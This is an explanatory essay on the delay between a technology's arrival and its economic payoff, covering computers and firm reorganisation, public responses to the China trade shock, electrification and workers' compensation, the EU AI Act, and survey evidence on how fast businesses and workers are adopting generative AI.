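According to The New York Review of Books, about 40 per cent of businesses in one sample invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80 per cent did by the 1990s. But US output per hour of work grew by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, down from 3.4 per cent between 1948 and 1973, as *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports in Issues in Science and Technology. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent in 1979–1994.

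Productivity then grew quickly for about a decade. US total factor productivity grew by 1.63 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.40 per cent a year from 2005 to 2017, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). Growth in output per hour fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to Syverson's 2022 slides on the same research, which have the same title.

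One explanation for the paradox, which Triplett (1999) considers in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Even in large firms around 1990, the yearly cost of computers was about 1 per cent of the value the firms added. At that share, a stock of computers that grows by 25 per cent a year and earns an ordinary return adds about a quarter of a percentage point to a firm's annual output growth. Computers could therefore be common in offices, as Solow observed, and still have little effect on the national figures.

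### The payoff over one year and over seven

National figures combine firms that used computers well with firms that did not. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, their measured contribution was up to five times as large.

An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2000), covers about 600 firms and sets out the method. The economists first calculated how much each firm's output had grown beyond what its labour and other equipment would explain. They then compared this with the growth of its computer capital:

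$$\Delta_n a_i = \alpha + \beta_n\,\Delta_n c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_n a_i$ is firm $i$'s productivity growth over $n$ years, and $\Delta_n c_i$ is the growth of its computer capital over the same years. The coefficient $\beta_n$ is the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1 per cent. Since computers cost about 1 per cent of value added, a $\beta_n$ of 0.01 means the output they add just covers their cost.

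Suppose a firm installs a computer system in 1988 and spends the next four years reorganising around it. Comparing 1987 with 1988 would show little of the benefit, while comparing 1987 with 1994 would show all of it. The table gives the draft's estimates for each interval. The second method allows for the possibility that firms change how many people they employ when they buy computers.

| Years compared | $\beta_n$, main method | $\beta_n$, second method |
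|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.044 |

The main method's estimates show most of the gain within four years, but they are noisy enough that the three-year figure is near zero. In the second method's estimates, the contribution is still rising at seven years, and eight years of data are too few to show where it stops.

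A computer can do calculations on the day it arrives, so if the machine alone produced the benefit, the one-year estimate should already be close to the seven-year one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that the difference comes from *complementary investment*, the reorganisation, training and redesign that a firm needs before it benefits from a new technology. Firms make these changes over several years, so only the longer comparisons capture their effects.

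Such investment can cost far more than the computers. *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review of the evidence, cites a survey of companies installing software to run their whole business. The typical project cost $20.5 million to start. Hardware made up less than 4 per cent of that and software another 16 per cent. The rest included consultants to redesign procedures and train the staff. A fivefold contribution from computers therefore overstates the profit, because firms had paid for much more than computers.

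### Other explanations for the delay

Errors in the data could produce the same pattern. If a surveyor misses some of a firm's computers one year and finds them the next, the firm appears to have bought computers that it already had. Such errors are large compared with the real changes in a single year, which pushes the one-year estimate towards zero, but they matter less over seven years. If they explain the pattern, computers brought large benefits from the start, and the rising estimates are not evidence of how long firms take to adjust.

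To deal with measurement error, Brynjolfsson and Hitt re-estimated $\beta_n$ using only the computer growth they could predict from other information, such as bond yields and the age of a firm's equipment. The new estimates are 0.020 at one year, 0.019 at five and 0.036 at seven, with wide margins of error. They report that the upward trend survives, but it is much weaker than in the table. Measurement error remains a serious rival explanation for at least part of the delay.

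Firms that were already doing well may also have bought more computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt mention a study by Doms, Dunne and Troske, which found that factories with advanced manufacturing technology had often been more productive before they installed it. But successful firms would presumably spend more on research too, and the estimated payoff to research, unlike the payoff to computers, did not rise when measured over longer intervals.

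The data also left out software and many of the people who ran the computers. Allowing generously for these missing costs, Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculate that a dollar spent on computing returned $1.20 in the short run and $1.80 in the long run. The missing costs explain much of the high return, but not why it was higher in the long run.

Firms may instead have learned simply by using computers, without investing in anything else. Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that this happened, but they cite the large consulting industry that sells such knowledge as evidence that much of the learning was deliberate and expensive. Whether a firm spends five years learning or reorganising makes little difference to the speed of adjustment.

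### Computers and the organisation of work

A medical products manufacturer that Brynjolfsson and Hitt call MacroMed shows what could go wrong. It bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of products. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines themselves. But experienced workers had learned to avoid stopping a machine to change products, and they kept avoiding it. The new machines were flexible enough for them to run much like the old ones.

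The managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site and chose young employees who knew little about the old methods. Productivity improved so much that the managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the same connection across many firms. They found that computers, reorganised workplaces and new products were complements, meaning that each was worth more to a firm that had the others. They define a reorganised workplace as one with self-managing teams, where workers have more say over the pace and method of their work.

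A working-paper version of *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* divides 345 surveyed firms into four groups, by whether they had more or less computing than the typical firm and whether their workers were more or less skilled. Firms high on both produced over 4 per cent more than firms low on both, with the same labour and capital. Firms high on only one did worse than firms low on both. This counts against the explanation that rich firms were merely buying more of everything good, because firms with one advantage should then have outperformed firms with neither.

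The results for computers and work organisation were less stark. Firms with only one of the two did about as well as firms with neither, and firms with both did better. In both cases, an old-fashioned firm had little to gain from changing one thing at a time.

The survey recorded each firm's organisation only once, near the end of the period. It cannot show how long reorganisation took, or whether firms reorganised because they had bought computers. Firms with decentralised workplaces increased their computing faster than their competitors, so some may have reorganised first.

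### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can make productivity look lower at first and higher later, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them design a new ordering system and train their colleagues instead of making goods. From the third year, all 100 make goods again and the system adds four units a year.

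| Period | Workers making goods | Workers building the system | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Productivity with the system counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1–2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Official statisticians count all 100 workers in the first two years but only 90 units of output, because they do not count the half-built system as output. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. In the third year they count the extra four units but not the system that helps make them, so measured productivity jumps by 16 per cent. The last column corrects both errors by counting the ten units' worth of work on the system as output while the firm builds it, and the system's four units of service as an input afterwards. Corrected productivity stays constant because the firm has only exchanged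 some goods now for more goods later.

In an economy where many firms are doing this at different times, the error in productivity growth for one type of capital is

$$g_{\text{measured}} - g_{\text{true}} = (m - 1)\,s\,(g_K - g_I)$$

where $m - 1$ is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment, $s$ is measured investment as a share of output, $g_K$ is the growth rate of the capital stock and $g_I$ is the growth rate of investment. Suppose computer investment is 1 per cent of output and each dollar brings nine dollars of hidden investment. If investment grows by 15 per cent a year and the stock by 10 per cent, official figures understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.01 × 5, or 0.45 percentage points. Once investment slows to less than the growth of the stock, they overstate it. When the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears even if firms are still reorganising.

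Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from firms' stock market values. Earlier research had found that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, and they attribute most of the excess to systems and skills that do not appear in the accounts. Their revised estimates put total factor productivity 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017.

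These figures do not explain the slowdown after 2004. The gap widened from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent over those thirteen years, which adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth, while measured growth had fallen by 1.23 points. In the 2018 draft, correcting for hidden investment makes the slowdown larger, because that investment had raised true growth even more in the preceding decade.

The J-curve also fits the original paradox less well than its name suggests. In the draft's estimates, the errors from hardware and software become noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. But Yang had earlier estimated, in work cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, that growth was understated by an average of more than one percentage point a year from the early 1980s. Such estimates depend heavily on how much of a company's share price is attributed to hidden investment, since the price can also be high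 because the company faces little competition.

### Gordon's objection

The economist Robert Gordon has a simpler explanation, which is that computers were a smaller invention than electricity. Electricity lit homes and ran household appliances as well as transforming factories, while computers mainly changed how people handle information. On this view, the surge after 1995 was short because there was less to gain. If he is right, the national record is evidence of how much computers had to offer, and a poor guide to how fast firms adapt.

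The studies of individual firms do not refute this. Computers can earn an excellent return on their cost and still add little to the whole economy's output if firms spend little on them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimate that computers added only 0.25 to 0.5 per cent a year to the output of the firms they studied. Some of that may have come at competitors' expense, which would make the gain to the economy smaller.

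Gordon also argued in 1999 that the productivity gains were largely in the industries that made computers, with little sign of them in the industries that used computers. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Brynjolfsson and Hitt note that Americans spent about 1.4 per cent of national income on computer hardware in 1997, and that its quality-adjusted price was falling by about 25 per cent a year. Buyers who spent the same amount each year therefore got enough extra computing to raise national productivity growth by about 0.35 percentage points, even if offices did not change how they worked.

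Brynjolfsson and Hitt reply that such comparisons are unfair to computer users. If an insurance company's computing budget stays the same while prices halve, statisticians record that it is using twice as much computing, so it must produce more just to keep its measured productivity from falling. Statisticians also struggle to measure what service firms produce. Official figures of the time showed banks as only about 80 per cent as productive as in 1977, when customers had to queue for a teller, and lawyers as only 65 per cent as productive.

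Later evidence supports Brynjolfsson and Hitt on this point. Productivity kept growing quickly in the early 2000s even though investment in computers had collapsed, including in industries that had invested heavily in them, as one would expect if firms were still learning to use what they had bought in the 1990s. But this rapid growth had ended by 2005, so Gordon may still be right about how important an invention the computer was.

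### Why the economy takes longer than a firm

Large firms seem to need four to seven years, and perhaps longer, to get most of the benefit from new computers. The American economy took much longer. Many businesses had computers in 1977, but productivity did not surge until 1995, and software investment was still growing faster than other investment in 2017.

Some of the delay in adopting computers came from firms waiting for them to get cheaper, as happened with electricity. The cost of processing information fell by more than 99.9 per cent between the 1960s and 2000, so a firm that computerised in 1995 rather than 1975 may have had good reason to wait.

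Firms took a long time to copy those that had succeeded with computers. MacroMed's competitors could buy the same machines, but they could not see how its employees worked, let alone copy their methods. A firm that changes only one thing may do worse than before, so its managers have to change several things at once without knowing which details made their rival successful.

New firms, like the cotton mills that started with electricity, avoid this problem because they have nothing old to undo. MacroMed had to build a new site to get the same advantage. But new firms raise the average only as they grow and older ones shrink or close. An old firm can survive for years if it has loyal customers and equipment already paid for. Closures also shift the burden of adjustment to employees, who may lose earnings for years after the economy has gained.

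A simple calculation shows how these delays combine. Suppose that every firm needs five years to reorganise, and that each year 5 per cent of the firms that have not yet begun either start copying the leaders or give way to new firms that do. After $t$ years, the share of the economy that has finished is

$$1 - e^{-0.05(t-5)} \quad \text{for } t > 5$$

which reaches half after 19 years and 90 per cent after 51. If firms could reorganise in one year instead of five, the economy would reach the halfway point only four years sooner, after 15 years. If twice as many firms started each year, it would get there after 12. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and firms probably copy one another faster once there are more examples to follow. But as long as most of the delay comes before firms begin, helping them to start sooner does more for the economy than helping them to reorganise faster.

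## Laws and public programmes

Governments, like firms, can take longer to start acting than to act. Their response to a new harm has three stages. *Noticing* lasts until people with the power to act accept that there is a problem. *Deciding* lasts until they pass a law or issue an order, so the date of a law marks only the end of this second stage. *Carrying out* lasts until help or protection reaches the people who need it.

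### Who paid for the trade shock

When Chinese imports closed American factories, most of the extra public money came from programmes unrelated to trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared changes in government payments between 1990 and 2007 across commuting zones with more and less exposure to these imports. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual payments rose by about $58 per resident.

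| Type of payment | Extra dollars per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | 18.27 |
| Retirement benefits | 10.00 |
| Disability benefits | 8.40 |
| Income assistance for poor households | 7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | 3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | 3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 |
| All payments, including types not listed | 57.73 |

Medical, retirement and disability benefits make up nearly two-thirds of the total. In dollar terms, they rose about 160 times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, the one programme meant for people who lost their jobs to imports. The figures for several types of benefit, including medical benefits and trade assistance, are imprecise, but the total is not. Trade assistance grew faster than any other type in percentage terms, but it had little effect because it came to only about $2 per American in 2007.

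The same $1,000 of imports also reduced wage and salary income by $549 a year per working-age adult. About two-thirds of Americans are of working age, so $58 per resident is roughly $90 per working-age adult, or a sixth of the lost income.

In the later study by Autor and colleagues, which runs to 2019, each additional point of exposure was associated with 4.03 percentage points more growth in payments per head. A zone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 0.66 points more exposed than one at the 25th, so its payments grew by about 2.7 percentage points more (4.03 × 0.66). (The paper prints 1.81 because it mistakenly multiplies 0.66 by the coefficient's t-statistic, 2.75.) Social Security and Medicare, the national pension, disability and health programmes, again account for most of the increase. Aid for poor households hardly responded in these data.

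Spending on Social Security and Medicare could rise without anyone noticing the trade shock or passing a law. A laid-off worker of 62 could claim a pension, and one with a bad back could apply for disability benefits, regardless of why the factory had closed. But people mostly qualify for these benefits by leaving work for good, which Autor and colleagues think may help explain why employment rates stayed down.

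### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The need for trade assistance was recognised years before any worker received it. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed it in 1954, when American officials were planning to lower tariffs, and Congress passed it in 1962. It offered laid-off workers an allowance, free training and help with moving. To qualify, they had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. According to Leibenluft (2026), *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. The first approvals came in November 1969.

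Congress loosened the test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. They approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then applied the rules more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years. The programme's largest expansion since the 1970s came in 2009, eight years after China joined the World Trade Organization and a year before its share of American imports levelled off. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

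During the trade shock, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years after a layoff for any services.

Workers who did get help seem to have benefited. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) followed about 300,000 laid-off workers using twenty years of records. The Labor Department assigns each group's application to an investigator largely by chance, and some investigators approve far more applications than others. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers whose investigators were lenient or strict.

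Workers who received the aid gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not receive it. Higher wages explain a third of the gain. In places with high unemployment, the aid also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry, changes that few people in exposed towns made on their own.

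But the yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, and Hyman estimates the programme's rate of return at between 0 and 9.1 per cent. An official evaluation in 2012 found a much worse result, a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. It followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession, and compared them with other unemployed people who may have differed in ways the data did not show. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, though it is most informative about borderline cases, where investigators might disagree.

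### Utility commissions and workers' compensation

State governments took about 25 years from the opening of the first power stations to settle how to control electricity prices. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, raised the matter in a speech to the industry in 1898. Wisconsin gave a state commission power over utilities' charges on 9 July 1907, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*. The last step was quick, since legislators had asked the economist John Commons to draft a law only in 1906, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*.

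Wisconsin also had an agency ready. It extended the powers of a railroad commission it had set up in 1905, according to *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies* from NARUC, the national association of state regulators. The commission still had to value each company's property and audit its accounts. Other states then copied the laws of Wisconsin and New York, which had acted in the same year. *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* finds that states adopted regulation sooner if they were short of generating capacity or few homes had electricity, so visible failures seem to have hastened the decision.

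Workers' compensation laws addressed another danger of the industrial age, accidents at work. Previously, injured workers usually had to show that their employer was at fault, and about half the families of people killed at work received nothing. Under the new laws, employers had to pay regardless of who was at fault. Counting only laws that lasted, 9 of the 48 states had one in 1911, 31 by 1915 and 42 by 1920, according to a table compiled by the economic historian Price Fishback.

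Workers' compensation laws spread faster than electric motors did. The share of US states with such laws rose from zero to more than 90 per cent between 1910 and 1929, while motors took 25 to 29 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of factory horsepower. One reason is that few influential people objected. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* attributes the speed to employers, workers and insurance companies all expecting to gain.

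Where courts or voters objected, the delay could be long. New York's highest court struck down a compulsory workers' compensation law of 1910, and the state had to amend its constitution before it could pass another in 1913. Missouri's legislature passed a law in 1919, but voters rejected the idea three times before accepting it in 1926. Mississippi did not pass a law until 1948.

The protection was also less complete than the dates suggest. Most states left out farm workers and domestic servants, and in 1940 the laws covered only about three-quarters of wages. Most laws also covered only accidents at first, not work-related diseases. California added these in 1915, and 23 states covered at least some of them by 1939, but the last states did so only by the 1980s. States that had accepted the principle quickly could still take decades to apply it to another kind of harm.

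### Electricity for farms

By 1915 engineers could send power 100 miles, and most American farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. But power companies doubted that rural lines would pay, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, an official history by the Rural Electrification Administration. In 1923 the companies' trade association set up a committee to study the question. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that only 3.2 per cent of farms had electricity in 1925 and 10.9 per cent in 1935.

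President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 to lend money for power lines. It had a clear task and $100 million, but its first year was frustrating. The power companies that applied wanted to charge farmers too much, so the agency lent mainly to farmer-owned cooperatives. The country had only 33 electric cooperatives in 1930, according to the Richmond Fed, and many states had no law for forming one. The agency's lawyers wrote a model law in 1937, and 23 states had passed it by 1940.

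One Minnesota cooperative took nearly two years to bring power to its first farms. Farmers founded it in November 1935, it received a loan in July 1936, and the first 45 farms had power in September 1937, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*. Nationally, the number of farms with electricity more than doubled in the programme's first five years. The Second World War then almost stopped construction, but by June 1949 more than 78 per cent of farms had electricity.

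The share without it had fallen from 89.1 to about 22 per cent in fourteen years. Under the partial-adjustment rule, $\tau$ is therefore

$$\tau = \frac{14}{\ln(89.1/22)} \approx 10 \text{ years}$$

At that rate, half the gap closes in about seven years, less than the twelve years between the industry's committee and the government's programme. The loans clearly sped up electrification, since the share of farms with electricity had barely moved between 1930 and 1935, though some farms would have got it anyway as incomes rose after the war.

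The power companies were wrong that farmers could not pay for the lines, so the long delay was not a sensible wait for a better plan. By 1960 fewer than 1 per cent of the loans were more than 30 days behind on payments. The government did charge 2 to 3 percentage points less interest than private lenders would have, so the companies were right that farmers needed help.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union noticed AI early and has spent the longest on the last stage. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

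EU bans on a few uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed that August. The main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already had safety rules. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, postponed that deadline to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

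If the new dates hold, the high-risk duties will start six and a half to seven and a half years after the Commission proposed them. A little over three of those years went to deciding on the duties, and the rest will go to preparing to carry them out.

### Emergency responses in 2020

Governments can also act within weeks. The World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. On 27 March the United States enacted about $2 trillion in relief, including payments of up to $1,200 per adult. The tax agency began depositing these payments about two weeks later and had made roughly 159 million by early June. Britain announced on 20 March that it would pay most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and employers could claim the money a month later.

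| Response | From proposal to law or order | From then until it first took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 8 years | 7 years |
| Rural electrification | 12 years, from the industry's committee | About 2 years in the Minnesota cooperative |
| EU high-risk AI duties | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 4 months, as now planned |
| US pandemic payments | Under 3 weeks | About 2 weeks |

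The decision was quick because the emergency was visible. Offices and shops closed in the same fortnight, and millions of people claimed unemployment benefits at once, so nobody had to wait for a study before acting. The visibility of the emergency does not explain why some people got their money sooner than others.

The relief law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to the self-employed. People who already qualified generally received the extra money within weeks, because states only had to increase existing payments. Many self-employed people waited until May while states built new application systems. Both groups faced the same emergency and were covered by the same law and paid by the same government, so the difference in speed depended mainly on whether an agency already had a way to pay them. Congress had chosen a flat $600 partly because many states' old computers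 could not calculate a different amount for each person.

The task was also simple. The tax agency needed an income figure and an address or bank account to send someone $1,200, while a trade assistance investigator had to work out why a factory had cut jobs. But simple rules let in people who should not have qualified. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits. Officials who ran trade assistance had been stricter, and turned away many workers whom imports had harmed.

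Developing vaccines was harder, but it was clear what would count as success. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. Governments ordered doses before they knew whether any vaccine worked, so companies could build up production during the trials. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived. The main Pfizer-BioNTech trial had about 44,000 volunteers, and because the virus was spreading widely, it took only a few months to show that vaccinated people fell ill far less often than those given a placebo.

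Before those eleven months began, researchers had already worked on this type of vaccine for decades and had studied related viruses after outbreaks in 2003 and 2012. Vaccines were also slow to reach low-income countries after authorisation, and fewer than one in ten people there had received a dose by the end of 2021.

Money and existing agencies help governments carry out a decision but do little to help anyone notice a harm that builds up slowly. After 2001, factories closed one town at a time over a decade, and Congress never faced a moment when it had to act. *The China Syndrome* appeared in an economics journal in October 2013, three years after China's share of American imports had levelled off.

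## Whether past speeds carry over to AI

Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities who think investors are confusing how fast AI improves with how fast businesses adopt it. AI may help to improve itself, they argue, but that does not make businesses adopt it any faster. Technologies have spread along S-curves because reorganising a company is expensive and regulators eventually step in, and the analysts expect AI to spread the same way.

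History supports arguments about AI takeoff speed only if whatever slowed earlier technologies also slows AI. Most factories had to wait for cheap electricity, and those near hydropower benefited within about ten years of getting it. People can use chatbots without a similar wait. But large firms took four to seven years, perhaps longer, to get most of the benefit from computers because they had to reorganise, and reorganising around AI may be no easier.

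### How many people use AI, and how much

Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about *generative AI*, which produces text, images or computer code. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) found that people had taken it up at work about as fast as they took up the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. At work and at home combined, generative AI had spread faster than either the computer or the internet.

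The table gives the first and latest results from the survey, as published in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
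| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Nearly half of workers use AI, but for only about one working hour in sixteen. The St. Louis Fed article describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

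These figures are already well above those that advocates of slow diffusion have used. Narayanan, who argues that adoption happens at human speed, put AI's share of work hours at 0.5 to 3.5 per cent and the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. In the latest survey, the share of hours was 6.3 per cent and the time saved was 2.2 per cent. However, workers estimate the savings themselves, and the time they save does not necessarily lead to more output.

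### How many businesses use it

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, when 3.7 per cent said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the figure was about 10 per cent by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which raised the figure to 17.3 per cent in November 2025. It reached 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

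Later that October the bureau changed the question again, this time to call the technology "Super Intelligence", as an executive order now requires (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference, since the next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

The surveys that used the "any business function" wording before that change cover about 0.88 years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, they imply a rate of spread of

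$$k = \frac{\ln\frac{0.246}{0.754} - \ln\frac{0.173}{0.827}}{0.88} \approx \frac{-1.12 + 1.56}{0.88} \approx 0.5$$

At that rate, AI would take about nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of businesses, roughly a third of the time electric motors took to cover the same range of factory horsepower. Half of businesses would be using it by early 2029 and 90 per cent by 2033. The rise from 3.7 to 10 per cent under the older wording gives almost the same $k$, which is some evidence that the estimate doesn't just reflect one unusual year. But nobody knows what share of businesses will eventually use AI, and a business counts as a user even if its only use in the fortnight was to have a chatbot rewrite an advertisement.

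Most business use of AI does seem limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines more detailed answers that the Census Bureau collected in the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about a tenth of the businesses the bureau contacted replied, though that still produced roughly 117,000 responses.

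Other sources give much higher figures. More than half of the businesses in spending data from Ramp, a financial software company, were paying for AI in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI.

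Part of the disagreement comes from counting firms of every size equally. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. By October 2026, about 41 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23 per cent of those with fewer than five. Ramp's customers may also be unusually keen on new software. The Census figures are the best guide to AI use at a typical business, but they understate how much of the economy AI has reached.

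### Spending has grown faster than use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The Chinese business outlet 财经网, in *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Most of the growth therefore probably came from people and firms that had already adopted AI, so a count of adopters would miss it.

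Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while the share of American work hours in which people used AI rose by about half in almost two years. Anthropic won business from competitors, so its revenue grew faster than the whole market. The FRED Blog reports that in 2026 it became the most widely paid-for AI provider in Ramp's data. But the survey of hours probably understates the growth in AI use, because it measures the time people spend using AI. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, can run all night and cost a lot without taking up anyone's working hours.

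Even $17 billion a quarter is only about 0.2 per cent of American national income, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. In 1997 Americans spent 1.4 per cent of national income on computer hardware. Anthropic is just one supplier, but the comparison helps explain how AI can be a huge business and still be hard to find in national productivity figures.

### Reasons to expect a faster spread

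Generative AI needs no new wiring because it runs on phones and computers that people already have. Employees can also start using it before their managers decide whether to adopt it. Bonney and colleagues found workers using it in 23 per cent of firms, more than the 18 per cent that reported using AI in a business function.

AI is also getting cheaper. A Chinese news report, 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites an index showing that the price of Anthropic's models per unit of text is at a record low. Firms had good reason to wait for cheaper computers, because anyone who bought early was stuck with the old machine. Customers mostly rent AI by the month or pay for what they use, so they lose little by starting now and switching when something better comes out. But a firm may still hesitate to redesign a department around a model that will be obsolete in six months.

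Firms built around AI could also displace those that adapt slowly. Offsetting Behaviour makes this argument in reply to the Citadel analysts, adding that a survey could find few workers relying on AI even while the firms that use it well are taking over the market. New cotton mills did start with electricity while old ones kept their steam engines, and Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms.

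But new firms need time to grow. Suppose they have 1 per cent of a market, and their sales relative to those of the older firms grow by 50 per cent a year, which would be extraordinarily fast. They would still need about eleven years to reach half the market ($\ln 99 / \ln 1.5 \approx 11.3$). This could happen much sooner in businesses like software, where a small company can serve millions of customers without building physical facilities, and much later in hospitals or construction.

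AI can do some of the reorganising itself, which may be its most important difference from earlier technologies. People had to redraw factory floor plans to suit the electric motor, but an AI system can write training manuals, move records from one database to another and rewrite the software a business runs on.

### Software that AI has rewritten

Old software is hard to replace because so much depends on it. Programmers usually patch it for years rather than rewrite it, much as mill owners kept their line shafts. In 2026, AI made rewriting software far cheaper.

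Jarred Sumner describes one case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner used Claude to convert it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub, which stores and manages programmers' code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer also estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would make the rewrite roughly three to seven times as fast.

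Brynjolfsson and Hitt's research on computers suggests that firms spend years on this sort of complementary work, so cutting it to months would be a big change. However, rewriting software is unusually easy for AI. The old program defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Everything that matters is written down, and if the new version fails, they can go back to the old one. Users may not notice the change or need retraining.

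Reorganising a factory or an office has few of these advantages. At MacroMed, the obstacle was experienced workers' habit of never stopping a machine. Nobody had written this habit down, and testing would not have revealed it before the machines arrived.

Software is also a small part of most reorganisations. In the business-wide projects that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite, if the software had been free, the typical project would have cost only about 16 per cent less. If AI had also halved the cost of everything except hardware and software, the total saving would have been about 56 per cent. AI's effect on speed therefore depends mostly on how much it can do beyond programming.

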